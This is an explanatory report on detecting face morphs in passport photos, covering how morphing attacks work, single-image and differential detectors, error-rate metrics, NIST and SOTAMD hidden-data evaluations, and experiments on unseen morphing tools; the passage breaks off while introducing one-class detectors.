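# Whether detectors of AI-generated deception hold up against unseen generators and adaptive attackers

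## Face morphs, morph detectors and how errors are counted

A detector of synthetic media is a program that gives a photograph, recording or piece of text a score, with a higher score meaning the item is more likely to be fake. Developers usually train it on genuine material and on fakes from tools they already have. In use, it also has to handle fakes from newer tools, files that have been compressed or printed, and deliberate attempts to evade it. A detector can do very well on its developers' own test files and still fail under any of these conditions, so the only way to know whether it works under them is to test it under them.

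A face morph is a photograph that blends the faces of two or more people so that each of them can pass as the person shown. Since 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published results for morph detectors tested on sequestered data. Developers submit their software and receive results, but never see the test photographs. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that this provides an independent measure of how well a detector generalizes beyond the material its developers had.

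### The passport attack

In many countries, passport applicants supply their own photograph, on paper or as a file, and no official is involved in taking it. *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks*, by Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues, describes how a wanted criminal could exploit this. The criminal finds an accomplice who looks somewhat similar, and they blend their portraits into one. The accomplice applies for a passport in person, under their own name, and submits the blended photo. The clerk decides that it looks enough like the applicant, and the office issues a passport with the blended photo stored in its chip. The criminal then uses the passport at an automated border gate, which compares a live picture of the criminal with the stored photo and opens because the two are similar enough.

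The passport is genuine, so checking its paper and printing won't reveal the fraud. Ngan and Grother call such a document "fraudulently obtained genuine". The idea goes back to *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014).

For the attack to work, a human examiner must find the morph realistic and similar to the applicant, and face recognition software must match it to both contributors (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026, *Arc2Morph*). The software is designed to recognise people in poor light, at odd angles and with a new haircut, and the tolerance this requires also lets through a face blended from two people. In one example from Scherhag and colleagues, a commercial system accepted any pair of pictures scoring above 0.5, and the live pictures of both contributors scored between 0.75 and 0.94 against the morph. Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *Printed and Scanned*,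 tested morphs from six tools on four current face recognition systems, each set to accept about 1 in 100 comparisons between different people. Between 93% and 99.7% of the morphs succeeded, depending on the tool and the system.

In 2018, a member of the German art collective Peng! applied for a passport at a local government office in Berlin with a photo that was half her and half Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. According to Vice's *German Art Activists Get Passport Using Digitally Altered Photo of Two Women*, the office approved the application and issued her an official German passport. The interior ministry replied that this was a one-off and not a sign of systematic manipulation. In 2010, twelve members of the Czech art group Ztohoven had already merged their ID pictures and lived as one another. Routine border and immigration work has uncovered other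 cases, but nobody knows how common morphs are.

### Three families of morphing tool

Landmark blending works directly on the two portraits. The software finds matching points on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, stretches each face in small triangles until the points coincide, and then averages the colours. If a point is slightly misplaced, the faces don't overlap there and a faint second outline, called a ghost, remains. The examples in *Optimal-Landmark-Guided Image Blending for Face Morphing Attacks* (2024) include doubled eyes, jagged edges along the face and breaks in fine detail where the triangles meet. Hair and necks are also hard to blend, since two people's hair rarely lines up. Some tools average the pixels outside the face, and *Enhancing Single-Image Facial Demorphing using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) traces visible artifacts in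 those areas to this averaging.

Morphs can also be made with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network that learned to produce pictures by competing with a second network trained to tell them from real photographs. The software converts each portrait into a list of numbers, mixes the two lists, and has the GAN generate a face from the result. Because the GAN generates the whole face from scratch, the morph should not have a doubled outline. Early versions posed little danger to passport offices because their images were so small. Di Domenico and colleagues note that MorGAN, one of the first, produced faces of 64 by 64 pixels, while later GAN methods reach 1,024 by 1,024.

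The traces a GAN leaves are harder to see. It builds a large picture by enlarging a small one, which tends to leave regular patterns in the picture's frequency spectrum (the breakdown of an image into coarse and fine detail). A program that measures the spectrum can detect these patterns even when a viewer notices nothing.

Diffusion models, the newest family, make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. For a morph, a mixture of the two faces' codes steers the process. The traces these models leave are less well understood. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) studied AI-generated images in general, not morphs. They compared generators by adding a little noise to each picture and measuring how much a neural network's description of it changed. Pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a related model changed less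 than real photographs did. Zhou and Wang suspect that the final decoding step in these models produces locally smooth pictures, without the fine grain of a camera sensor, though they say their measurements do not prove this. If they are right, one family of generators leaves too much fine-scale pattern and another too little, so a detector that looks for only one of these signs could miss the other.

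For a long time, landmark morphs were the stronger attack because neural networks produced convincing faces that did not resemble both contributors closely enough. Landmark morphs have now largely lost that advantage. Di Domenico and colleagues built a deep-learning tool whose morphs fool face recognition about as well as landmark morphs do.

A morphed photo may not contain any of these traces. Researchers need thousands of morphs, so they generate them with a script and leave the flaws in, while an attacker needs only one and can retouch it by hand. Scherhag and colleagues warn that a detector trained on scripted morphs may come to depend on flaws that a careful attacker would have removed.

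### What each type of detector has to work with

A single-image detector (S-MAD) examines only the suspect photo, which is often all a passport office has when it handles a first application. With no other photo for comparison, the detector can only look for traces of blending or generation in skin texture, edges or the frequency spectrum. *FD-MAD* (2026), for instance, describes a detector that measures how far a face's spectrum departs from that of a natural photograph.

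A detector trained on landmark morphs learns to detect ghosting and broken edges, so it may miss a GAN morph that has neither. Ngan and Grother report that single-image detectors work on morphs from a given tool if their training included examples from it, but that accuracy on other morphs "is often very poor".

A differential detector (D-MAD) compares the suspect photo with a trusted photo of the person presenting the document. At a border gate, the camera takes the trusted photo. A passport office handling a renewal may have the applicant's earlier photos on file. The detector checks whether the suspect photo shows only this person or a mix of this person and somebody else. Most such detectors build on face recognition, and in NIST's tests their accuracy varied less from one morphing tool to the next. They cannot be used where no trusted photo exists.

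### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Both types of detector end in a score, and somebody has to pick the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. The miss rate is the share of morphs that the detector passes as genuine. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine photos that it flags as morphs. (A genuine photo here is an unmorphed photograph of one person; the literature says "bona fide".)

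The abbreviations have changed recently. ISO/IEC's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025) uses MACER (morphing attack classification error rate) for the miss rate and BSCER (bona fide sample classification error rate) for the false alarm rate. Older work uses APCER and BPCER. NIST switched from BPCER to BSCER in June 2025, but some new papers still use the old pair.

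Suppose a laboratory runs a detector on 1,000 genuine photos and 100 morphs. At one threshold, it raises 10 false alarms and misses 28 morphs, so the false alarm rate is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%, and the miss rate is 28 out of 100, or 28%. The laboratory then loosens the threshold so that a lower score triggers an alarm. The detector might now flag 50 genuine photos and miss only 12 morphs, for rates of 5% and 12%. It catches 16 more morphs and raises 40 more false alarms, but the detector itself is no better or worse than before.

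| Threshold | False alarms (of 1,000) | Missed morphs (of 100) | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 3 | 41 | 0.3% | 41% |
| Strict | 10 | 28 | 1% | 28% |
| Looser | 50 | 12 | 5% | 12% |
| Looser still | 80 | 8 | 8% | 8% |

A miss rate therefore means little without the corresponding false alarm rate. The summary table in NIST's *FATE MORPH* compares every detector's miss rate at a false alarm rate of 0.003, which means three in a thousand genuine photos are wrongly flagged. The top row of the invented example uses this false alarm rate, and the detector there misses 41% of the morphs.

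Researchers also summarize the whole trade-off in a single number. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent, which is 8% in the example. The other common choice is the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots catches against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. The example has 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 possible pairs of a morph and a genuine photo. If the morph scores higher in 96,000 of them, the AUC is 0.96, compared with 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

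Both numbers make a detector look somewhat better than it would in practice, because neither depends on choosing a threshold in advance. To find the EER, the tester tries every threshold on test data whose answers are already known, whereas a passport office has to fix its threshold first. *REALIS* (2026), a test of detectors of AI-generated images, shows how much this can matter. One detector there had an AUC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of the fakes at its fixed threshold. Although it tended to score fakes higher than real photographs, almost all the scores for both were below the threshold.

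### An equal error rate above 50%

A detector with no signal has an EER of 50%, because at any threshold it flags the same share of morphs and genuine photos. If it flags 30% of the genuine photos, it also flags 30% of the morphs and misses the other 70%, so the two error rates are equal only when it flags half of each. Some detectors do worse than this, with published EERs of 80% and more.

If the EER in the example above were 80%, the detector would flag 800 of the 1,000 genuine photos and pass 80 of the 100 morphs at the EER threshold. The typical genuine photo would therefore have a higher "fake" score than the typical morph, which is the reverse of the correct order. At an EER of 100%, every genuine photo would score higher than every morph.

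Scores like these contain a good deal of information. Anyone who knew they were reversed could treat low scores as suspicious and get an EER of 20% in the first case and 0% in the second. An AUC below 0.5 likewise means the order is inverted, and *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0 as a perfect inverse classifier. Reversing the scores doesn't help a detector with no signal. Without that correction, though, a reversed detector is worse than one with no signal, because it sends honest applicants to an interview and lets the morphs through.

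In the test by Paulo and colleagues, printing and scanning the photographs reversed the FD-MAD detector's scores for four of the six morphing tools. Its average EER across the six tools was 5.10% on digital files and 77.51% after the team printed the same photographs and scanned them at 600 dots per inch. The EER on the scans was 100% for three tools, 99.6% for a fourth, and 27% and 38% for the other two. Those last two rates are poor, but they are below 50%, so the scores were not reversed. Flipping the scores of all scanned photos would therefore fix the detector for four tools and make it worse for two, and the office can't know which tool an applicant used.

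Zhou and Wang checked whether a programming error, such as a misplaced minus sign, could explain a similar reversal in their own results. One of the scores they tested assumes that real photographs change less than fakes under added noise. At a middling noise level, it had an AUC of 0.93 on pictures from BigGAN and 0.41 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. A wrong sign would have reversed the results for all seven generators, but only two were reversed. The raw measurements, before any AUC was computed, also had the real and fake pictures in the wrong order. The AUC pooled over all the generators was 0.69, which does not show that two of them were reversed.

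Averages near 50% need the same caution. Another detector in the print-and-scan test had EERs ranging from 6% to 89% across the individual tools, yet its average was 54%, close to what random guessing would give. A single EER just above 50%, however, may be due to chance alone, particularly with only 204 genuine photos in the test.

### New tools, changed channels and adaptive attackers

Three different things can go wrong between the laboratory and the passport office, and they call for different tests.

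A morph may come from a new generator, meaning a tool whose output was not in the detector's training data. Testers can imitate this by keeping one tool's morphs out of the training set and measuring the miss rate on them, or by using a tool the developers have never had access to.

Another is a changed channel, where the tool may be familiar but the picture has reached the detector by a different route, such as through a printer and scanner or repeated compression. Scherhag and colleagues point out that even a high-end photo printer loses some of the information in a picture, and that saving a file in a lossy format permanently removes fine detail. Many of the traces are in that detail. Genuine photos are changed by the same route, so a new channel can increase false alarms as well as misses. The natural test is to run the same photographs through the detector before and after they pass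 through the channel.

New generators and changed channels are both forms of distribution shift, which is any difference between a detector's training data and the data it is used on. Both shifts can happen without anyone intending to fool the detector.

An adaptive attacker deliberately changes the fake in response to the detector, using knowledge of how it works or feedback from it. Whether a change counts as adaptation depends more on what the attacker knows than on what happens to the picture. An accomplice who hands in a paper print because the office accepts nothing else has changed the channel, but one who chooses paper after learning that the office's detector fails on prints has adapted. Retouching a morph by hand until it looks right is not adaptation in this sense unless the detector's response guides the retouching.

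When a new tool or channel appears, a laboratory can collect a sample and estimate the error rate, which should hold for as long as the same tools and channels remain in use. But an adaptive attacker chooses which morph to submit, so this estimate can understate the attacker's chance of success. If a detector misses 5% of morphs on average, an attacker who can test fifty versions in private will probably find one that passes and submit it.

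## Tests on morphs that developers never see

NIST's evaluation of morph detectors has been open since June 2018, and developers anywhere in the world can enter for free. They submit their detector as compiled software, which NIST staff run offline. The software receives each photo with a label saying whether the photo is purely digital, printed and scanned, or of unknown origin. It returns a verdict (morph or not) and a score from 0 to 1. The verdict depends on a threshold set by the developer, but NIST can use the scores to calculate error rates at any other threshold.

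### Three tiers of morphs and a million mugshots

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) sorts the morphs into three tiers of quality. The lowest has 1,183 morphs from a public website, with obvious flaws. The middle tier comes from automated research tools, which can produce thousands of morphs. Some of these tools average the two entire photographs, and others blend only the face and keep one person's hair and background. The top tier is much smaller because good morphs take work to make. It has 323 that people made by hand with commercial software, 108 from the University of Lincoln, and 61 that were printed and scanned.

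To measure false alarms, NIST also needs genuine photos. It uses the portraits that went into the morphs, which keeps the quality of the two groups similar. But several of the morph sets come from only 254 portraits, too few to measure a rate of one in a thousand, since a single false alarm is 0.4%. NIST therefore also runs every detector on about 1.05 million police mugshots and 872,000 visa photos. However, mugshots and morphs come from different cameras and have different histories, so a detector might tell them apart for reasons unrelated to morphing.

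The choice of genuine photos greatly affected the results. One detector from Hochschule Darmstadt, a German university, flagged 71% of the genuine mugshots as morphs but almost none of the genuine visa photos, even though the detector and its built-in threshold were the same in both runs.

Image size has a similar effect. Ngan and colleagues made morphs with 1,200 pixels between the eyes and shrank them in steps down to 75 pixels. At a fixed threshold, larger images led to fewer false alarms and more missed morphs, though the strength of the effect varied by detector. An office that sets its threshold on photos of one size should therefore expect more false alarms on smaller photos and more missed morphs on larger ones.

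NIST has added new morphing methods as they appeared. Its 2022 results include a set of morphs made with MIPGAN-II, a GAN tool. Mei Ngan, who works on the evaluation, said in May 2026 that NIST had recently added two diffusion methods, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Some of the methods are public, so developers can download them and train on their output. Ngan and Grother write that NIST keeps others secret, along with the photographs.

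### The results in 2020

All the detectors submitted by July 2020 came from universities in Darmstadt, Bologna and Norway. The single-image detectors were close to useless at any practical threshold. At the 1% false alarm rate NIST used to compare them, with one exception, every detector missed at least 88% of the morphs in every digital set.

Flaws visible to people did not make morphs easier for the software to detect. The website morphs had such flaws, yet all eight single-image detectors for which NIST could compute a miss rate missed at least 99% of them. Allowing ten times as many false alarms helped considerably with morphs from some automated tools, of which the best detectors then missed 20% to 40%, but it helped little with the hand-made morphs. The best detector still missed 90% of those, even when it wrongly flagged one genuine photo in ten.

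The differential detectors, which also use a trusted photo of the person, did no better at a 1% false alarm rate. At 10%, however, one from Darmstadt that builds on face recognition missed between 2% and 16% of the morphs, depending on the set. No single-image detector came close to that across so many morphing tools. But at its built-in threshold, the Darmstadt detector wrongly flagged 2% of the genuine, good-quality portraits used to make one group of morphs, and 30% of genuine visa photos when the trusted photo came from a webcam, which is closer to the situation at a border gate.

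### The detector that knew its own university's morphs

The exception among the single-image detectors came from the University of Bologna. One of NIST's morph sets was made with software built on techniques that Bologna's researchers had published. At a 1% false alarm rate, Bologna's detector missed 5% of the morphs in that set and at least 90% in every other digital set.

| Morph set | Missed at 1% false alarms | Missed at 10% false alarms |
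|---|---|---|
| Bologna's own technique | 5% | 0% |
| "Complete" (automated) | 90% | 20% |
| "Combined" (automated) | 91% | 22% |
| "Splicing" (automated) | 91% | 30% |
| University of Lincoln | 90% | 69% |
| "Global Morph" (automated) | 100% | 76% |
| Hand-made, commercial software | 100% | 97% |
| Public website | 100% | 99% |

The source photographs for the Bologna set were sequestered, so the detector had not memorised them. It had presumably learned what Bologna's morphing process does to a picture. Training adjusts a detector until it separates the morphs from the genuine photos it is given, and it can use any consistent difference to do so. If every morph in the training data comes from one program, the easiest difference to learn may be how that program warps triangles, smooths edges or evens out colours. This signature is an excellent clue for detecting morphs from that program,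 but nothing in the training pushes the detector to learn what all morphs have in common.

With the looser threshold in the last column of the table, however, the detector caught 70% to 80% of the morphs in three sets that Bologna had not made. So part of what it learned carried over to some other tools, but hardly at all to the website and hand-made morphs, and the false alarm rate at that threshold was too high for a passport office to accept.

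The 5% may also reflect something other than morphing. At its built-in threshold, the detector flagged 64% of the genuine portraits used to make the Bologna morphs, compared with 9% of the mugshots and 1% of the visa photos. It seems to have reacted partly to something already in those portraits before blending, such as an effect of the camera or processing. NIST calculated the 5% using mugshots as the genuine photos. The result could have been much worse with the source portraits, though the comparison would have been rough because there were only 64 of them.

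NIST says the result needs caveats. It concludes that developers should train detectors on one collection of morphs and test them on another.

### Progress since then, mostly with a second photo

NIST kept using the same 323 hand-made morphs, so the results show how detection has changed. *FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022) reports the share that detectors missed at a 1% false alarm rate. In September 2019, every detector missed all of them. Two years later, the best missed 98.5%. By November 2022, a differential detector from the German company secunet missed 35.7%, while the best single-image detector still missed 95.4%. With so few morphs, chance could move the secunet figure by about five points either way, which is small compared with the difference between the two detectors.

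Across all the morph sets, the secunet detector missed between 9% and 36% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, it missed 100%, so about one genuine case in a thousand must have scored as high as practically every morph. Ngan and colleagues called lower false alarm rates the new challenge for differential detectors.

NIST now compares detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, which falls between those two points. Its current miss rates are therefore not comparable with the older ones, measured at 1%. The secunet results from 2022 show how much difference a stricter threshold can make.

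NIST reported in August 2025 that single-image detectors can catch up to 100% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate if their training included examples from the software that made the morphs. On morphs from unfamiliar software, their accuracy can drop to "well below 40%". The best differential detectors catch 72% to 90% of morphs from both open-source and closed-source tools. They therefore miss 10% to 28%, which is similar to secunet's 9% to 36% in 2022.

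Single-image detectors have become much better since 2020, but only at detecting morphs made with known tools. The pattern that made Bologna's result an exception in 2020 is now typical.

New types of morph were still a problem for single-image detectors in Ngan's May 2026 update, according to Biometric Update. A leading differential detector that she gave as an example caught about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one in a hundred genuine photos. She nevertheless argued that the best systems were very close to being useful in practice. A detector that catches 72% of morphs is clearly better than none, if someone can handle the false alarms.

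Companies now submit much of the software. NIST's additions in 2025 and January 2026 include two more versions from secunet, one from Vision-Box and one from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Germany. NIST has also added a track for demorphing, in which the software must recover pictures of the original people from a morph.

A separate track tests whether face recognition software can reject morphs. The 2022 results show a trade-off here too. One program matched both contributors to the morph only 4.8% of the time, but it failed to recognise 11.2% of honest people. A later version from the same developer failed to recognise only 1.2% of honest people, but it accepted 39% of morphs. According to Ngan's 2026 figures, ordinary face recognition has become much more accurate over the past seven years, with little or no gain in resistance to morphs.

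### A European database with more careful morphs

The other large source of hidden test data is a European project called SOTAMD (State of the Art of Morphing Detection). The Dutch National Office for Identity Data began leading the one-year project in 2019, with Germany's federal criminal police and four universities as partners. Hochschule Darmstadt's *SOTAMD* lists the European Union's Internal Security Fund as the funder. The project built a database of morphs closer to what a serious criminal might submit.

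To build the dataset for *Morphing Attack Detection* (2020), Raja, Ferrara and colleagues photographed 150 people in a studio, following passport rules, and took ten more pictures of each person at real or mock border gates. They chose 75 pairs of people who resembled each other in face, age, sex and ethnicity. The universities morphed each pair with their own tools, once with equal shares of both faces and once with one person contributing only 30%. In the unequal version, the person with the smaller share represents the criminal, and the other represents the accomplice who has to get past the clerk.

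Most of the work went into hiding traces of the morphing. The software replaced backgrounds, evened out colours, suppressed hard edges and, in one case, swapped the whole eye region to avoid a double iris. Somebody then retouched 570 of the 2,045 digital morphs by hand in Photoshop or a similar program, cleaning up eyelids, nostrils and irises. The team also printed and scanned many of the pictures, which gave another 3,703 morphs.

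Morphing software changes the size of a picture, so a detector could have scored well from dimensions alone. To prevent this, Raja and colleagues cropped and resized the genuine photos until the distances between the eyes had the same distribution as in the morphs. NIST's million mugshots were not matched this way, so SOTAMD is better for checking whether a detector responds to morphing itself. But SOTAMD has only 300 genuine digital photos, so for single-image detectors a false alarm rate of 1% is three photos and NIST's 0.3% is less than one. NIST's test is therefore better for measuring very low false alarm rates.

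Developers upload their programs to the Bologna Online Evaluation Platform, which the University of Bologna built on a system it had used for fingerprint software since 2009. A server runs each program without an internet connection. According to *Evaluating Morphing Attack Detectors* (Pellegrini, 2024), the server also shuffles the pictures so that a program cannot gain anything from their order.

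### Results on the digital photos

The Bologna platform fixes the share of morphs that a detector may miss and reports how many genuine photos the detector then flags. NIST does the reverse. The table gives the first results on SOTAMD's digital pictures and describes each detector by what it examines.

| What the detector examines | Type | EER | False alarms if at most 10% of morphs pass | False alarms if at most 1% pass |
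|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition features | Differential | 4.5% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| Face left after undoing the morph | Differential | 14.2% | 17.2% | 64.6% |
| Texture in blocks | Differential | 33.5% | 52.8% | 74.8% |
| Positions of facial landmarks | Differential | 37.1% | 71.7% | 95.7% |
| Texture through learned filters | Differential | 45.9% | 78.3% | 93.8% |
| 3D shape and reflected light | Differential | 52.0% | 89.7% | 98.6% |
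| Colour and texture at several scales | Single-image | 31.8% | 65.0% | 91.7% |
| Features from a trained image network | Single-image | 39.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Texture in blocks | Single-image | 41.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Camera sensor noise | Single-image | 44.8% | 100% | 100% |

The single-image detectors performed close to chance. Three of them could catch 90% of the morphs only by flagging every genuine photo as well. Results on the printed and scanned pictures were similarly poor.

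Four of the six differential detectors, which use a second photo, had EERs between 33% and 52%, no better than the single-image group. The one that clearly worked compares the two photos using a network trained for face recognition. Raja and colleagues reason that this network could not have learned to rely on the flaws of particular morphing tools because it was not trained on morphs. They give much the same explanation for the runner-up, which tries to subtract the live face from the suspect photo and also needed no training on morphs.

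Many of these detectors had performed well in their developers' own papers. Raja and colleagues suggest that performance dropped because the new morphs were harder to detect and because the detectors had specialised too much in their laboratories' training data. The experiment can't separate these two causes, because the people, tools and retouching in the hidden set all differed from those in the old data.

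Even the best detector made more errors on the morphs that matter most. Its EER was about 2% across all morphs with a 30% share, but about 6% on those that fooled both of the commercial face recognition systems the team used as a check. A test set with many weak morphs makes a detector look better than it is, because a morph that neither contributor can use at a gate is easy to catch and does little harm. Retouching morphs by hand made only a small difference to the differential detectors on average.

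Newer test sets on the platform address some of this. The University of Bologna's *Single-image Morph Attack Detection* describes one from a later European project, iMARS, with 25,200 morphs made by 16 morphing algorithms. Its "hard" subset contains only the morphs that three commercial systems matched to both contributors in all ten attempts. The test set still uses the same 300 genuine photos.

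### What hidden data protects against

The main danger in testing on one's own data is gradual tuning. A team trains a detector, looks at the morphs it missed, changes something and tests again. After enough rounds, the detector fits the peculiarities of that test set, even if the team acted honestly and never trained on the test pictures. Raja and colleagues point out that splitting the data into training and test parts doesn't prevent this, because the researchers can still look at every case and adjust the detector.

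Developers can't inspect sequestered data, but they still learn something about it from each result, particularly on the Bologna platform, which breaks error rates down by features such as age, morphing algorithm and retouching. A developer could submit dozens of variants and keep the one that happens to score best. The platform limits this by making participants wait 15 days between submissions to the same benchmark, which allows about 24 a year.

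Hidden tests also stop developers from quietly dropping an awkward group of photos or picking genuine photos that suit them. The tester also decides how to count pictures the software fails to process. NIST leaves these failures out of the error rates and lists them separately. In 2020, one single-image detector could not process 29% of the mugshots. The University of Bologna counts each failure as an alarm, which raises the false alarm rate of a detector that cannot process some genuine photos. The same detector could therefore get quite different results on the two platforms.

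NIST's 2020 report covers every algorithm submitted up to then, but participants on the Bologna platform see their results first and decide whether to make them public. Pellegrini reports that by January 2024 the platform had evaluated 174 single-image algorithms and published results for 19. For differential detectors, it had published results for 30 out of 282. Some of the unpublished entries were surely early drafts or repeated attempts, but people are more likely to publish good results than bad ones, so the public table probably makes detectors look better than they are. A 2020 contest on the platform ended without published results because the University of Bologna required participants to publish before the deadline and none did.

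### What it leaves open

Even when the test photographs are hidden, a detector may have been trained on morphs from the same tool. Bologna's detector scored its 5% on sequestered pictures in an independent test, without cheating, but the result is almost no evidence of how well it works on other tools. A good score on hidden data can mean that the detector recognises morphs in general, or that its developer trained it on the same tools the testers used. NIST's secret morphing methods help to distinguish these cases. They are a stronger safeguard than secret photographs, although a secret method may still resemble a public one closely enough to leave similar traces.

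Testers decide which tools to include in a test set, how many morphs to make with each, and how similar the paired people are. These choices affect the results even for differential detectors. For the printed and scanned part of SOTAMD, University of Bologna's *Result of algorithm MagFace 1 on DMAD-SOTAMD_P&S-1.0* gives an EER of 2.8% for morphs from one tool and 9.0% for those from another. The difference may be due to the pairing rather than the tool, because the harder morphs came from the University of Twente, where, according to Raja and colleagues, the team had paired people who looked especially alike.

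Test sets also lag behind the morphing methods available to attackers. Kiran Raja, who led the SOTAMD paper, told the May 2026 workshop that diffusion morphs were the hardest to detect, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. NIST had added its two diffusion methods only recently, so most of its published results don't cover them. Good new sets take a long time to make because someone has to check and retouch the images. *CITeR High-Quality Morph Datasets*, by Nasrabadi, Dawson and colleagues, describes a shortage of high-quality morphs for both training and testing, and a group of American universities is working on new sequestered ones.

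An average miss rate, like a pooled AUC, can hide a detector's failure on one tool. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of morphs from ten tools, and a detector misses 10% of the morphs from nine of them and all of the morphs from the tenth. Its overall miss rate is only 19%, but a criminal who uses the tenth tool will get past it every time. Testers can report this weakness only if their test set includes that tool.

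## Experiments that hold out a morphing tool

Researchers who train their own detector know which morphing tools made the morphs in its training set. They can leave out one tool's morphs and test the detector on those. With five tools, they can leave out each one in turn and get five results.

How hard this test is depends on what stays in the training set. If the held-out tool is a new version of one that stays in, the detector has practically been trained on it already. If all the morphs come from the same source photographs, the test morphs share their camera, lighting and background with the training morphs, and only the tool is new. A stricter experiment therefore changes the source photographs too.

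### Training on one tool at a time

In *Generalized Single-Image-Based Morphing Attack Detection Using Deep Representations from Vision Transformer*, Zhang, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025) changed only the morphing tool. They used portraits of 140 people from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge (FRGC), a collection with well-controlled poses and lighting, to make 2,500 morphs with each of five tools. Two of these blend landmarks and three use GANs.

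Their detector uses a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates every patch to all the others. The network had already learned to classify ordinary pictures, and the team left it unchanged. It turns each photo into 1,024 numbers, and a simple classifier learns to separate morphs from genuine photos using those numbers. The team trained the classifier on one tool at a time and tested it on all five. These are the EERs on digital photos for three of the training tools:

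| Trained on | Landmark tool I | Landmark tool II | StyleGAN | MIPGAN-I | MIPGAN-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark tool I | 0.5% | 23.5% | 2.6% | 11.2% | 8.4% |
| StyleGAN | 5.2% | 37.9% | 0.0% | 21.6% | 18.0% |
| MIPGAN-I | 7.4% | 32.8% | 8.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |

The detector made almost no errors on the tool it had trained on. After training on MIPGAN-I, it also did well on MIPGAN-II, which uses the same method with a newer GAN. In an experiment that held out MIPGAN-II but kept MIPGAN-I in the training data, this would have looked like success on an unseen tool.

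Otherwise, a tool's family was a poor predictor of how well the detector would do on its morphs. After training on the first landmark tool, the detector did far better on StyleGAN morphs than on morphs from the other landmark tool. After training on StyleGAN, it did better on the first landmark tool than on the two MIPGAN tools, which build on StyleGAN. The other seven detectors in the comparison showed the same pattern, some to an extreme degree. One trained on the first landmark tool had an EER of 0.2% on StyleGAN and 49.6% on the second landmark tool. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the second landmark tool to its post-processing, which cleans up the finished morph. A detector that does well on one landmark tool's morphs may therefore do badly on another's.

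Zhang and colleagues report a mean EER of 13.6% for their detector, the lowest of the eight. That mean includes five tests on the tool the detector had trained on, and without them it rises to 16.4%. The higher figure is still approximate, because the detector's digital figures after training on the second landmark tool match another detector's to the last digit in the full results, which looks like a copying error.

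For the GAN morphs, the team also ran genuine photos through the GAN without mixing two people, so that the classifier would learn the signs of morphing instead of the signs of a GAN. This makes the experiment cleaner but removes a useful clue, since a real passport photo has no reason to contain traces of a GAN.

### Changing the photographs as well

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Attack-Agnostic Features for Morphing Attack Detection*, Colbois and Marcel (2024) varied both the morphing tool and the source photographs. They used photographs from FRGC, from FFHQ, a Flickr collection much more varied than FRGC, and from the Face Research Lab London set (FRLL), which has uniform portraits of 102 people. They morphed all three sets with two landmark tools, two GAN tools and one diffusion tool, MorDIFF. For the held-out tests, they trained detectors on morphs from only one of these three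 families of tools and tested them on the other two.

Most of Colbois and Marcel's detectors reuse a large vision model that learned from real pictures, such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions, or AIM, which learned from 12.8 billion images to predict the next patch of a picture from the patches before it. The model summarises each photo as a long list of numbers, called features. Colbois and Marcel compressed the features and trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The vision model never trains on morphs, so only the classifier's weights can adapt to one tool's flaws. For comparison, they also trained a smaller network, MixFaceNet, letting all its layers adjust to the morphs.

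The table gives the lowest and highest EER across the families in each test.

| Tools | Source of training photos | Source of test photos | MixFaceNet | CLIP features | AIM features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | FRGC | FRGC | 0% | 0–0.1% | 0% |
| Known | FFHQ | FFHQ | 5.3–7.1% | 0.4–1.7% | 0.05–0.2% |
| Unseen family | FRGC | FRGC | 0.1–2.7% | 0–5.2% | 0–33.8% |
| Unseen family | FFHQ | FFHQ | 18.1–34.6% | 0.9–8.3% | 11.2–27.9% |
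| Known | FRGC | FRLL | 12.8–28.9% | 4.9–7.8% | 1.5–23.5% |
| Known | FFHQ | FRLL | 1.5–11.8% | 0.5–3.4% | 0% |

Results on FRGC alone understate how much unseen tools matter. MixFaceNet's worst result there was 2.7%, but on the more varied FFHQ photos, the same network trained in the same way had EERs of 18% to 35% on unseen families.

The tests on FRLL show why the source photographs matter. MixFaceNet, trained on morphs from all five tools, made no errors on FRGC, but its EER was 13% to 29% when the morphs and genuine photos came from FRLL. The tools were the same, so part of what it had learned must have concerned the FRGC photographs. FRGC portraits are so uniform that a detector can learn what an untouched one looks like and flag anything different, including genuine portraits from another studio. Training on the varied FFHQ photos made this shortcut less useful, and almost every detector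 did better on FRLL.

CLIP was rarely the best, but its highest EER in the table is 8.3%. AIM was perfect in some tests and had an EER of 33.8% in another, on landmark morphs after training only on diffusion morphs. A passport office can't choose which tools and cameras its applicants use, so CLIP's steadiness is probably worth more to it than AIM's best results. (The ranking changes again when the test photos are printed and scanned.)

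Colbois and Marcel did not test an unseen family together with a new source of digital photos, so the table doesn't show their combined effect. Training on one family also meant training on fewer morphs, which may explain some of the increase in errors. The FRLL results are based on only 204 genuine photos.

### Detectors that train only on genuine photos

A one-class detector is trained only on genuine photos, so researchers don't have to choose which morphing tools to train it on. It learns what genuine photos look like and flags anything unusual, in the hope that this will catch morphs from any tool, including future ones.

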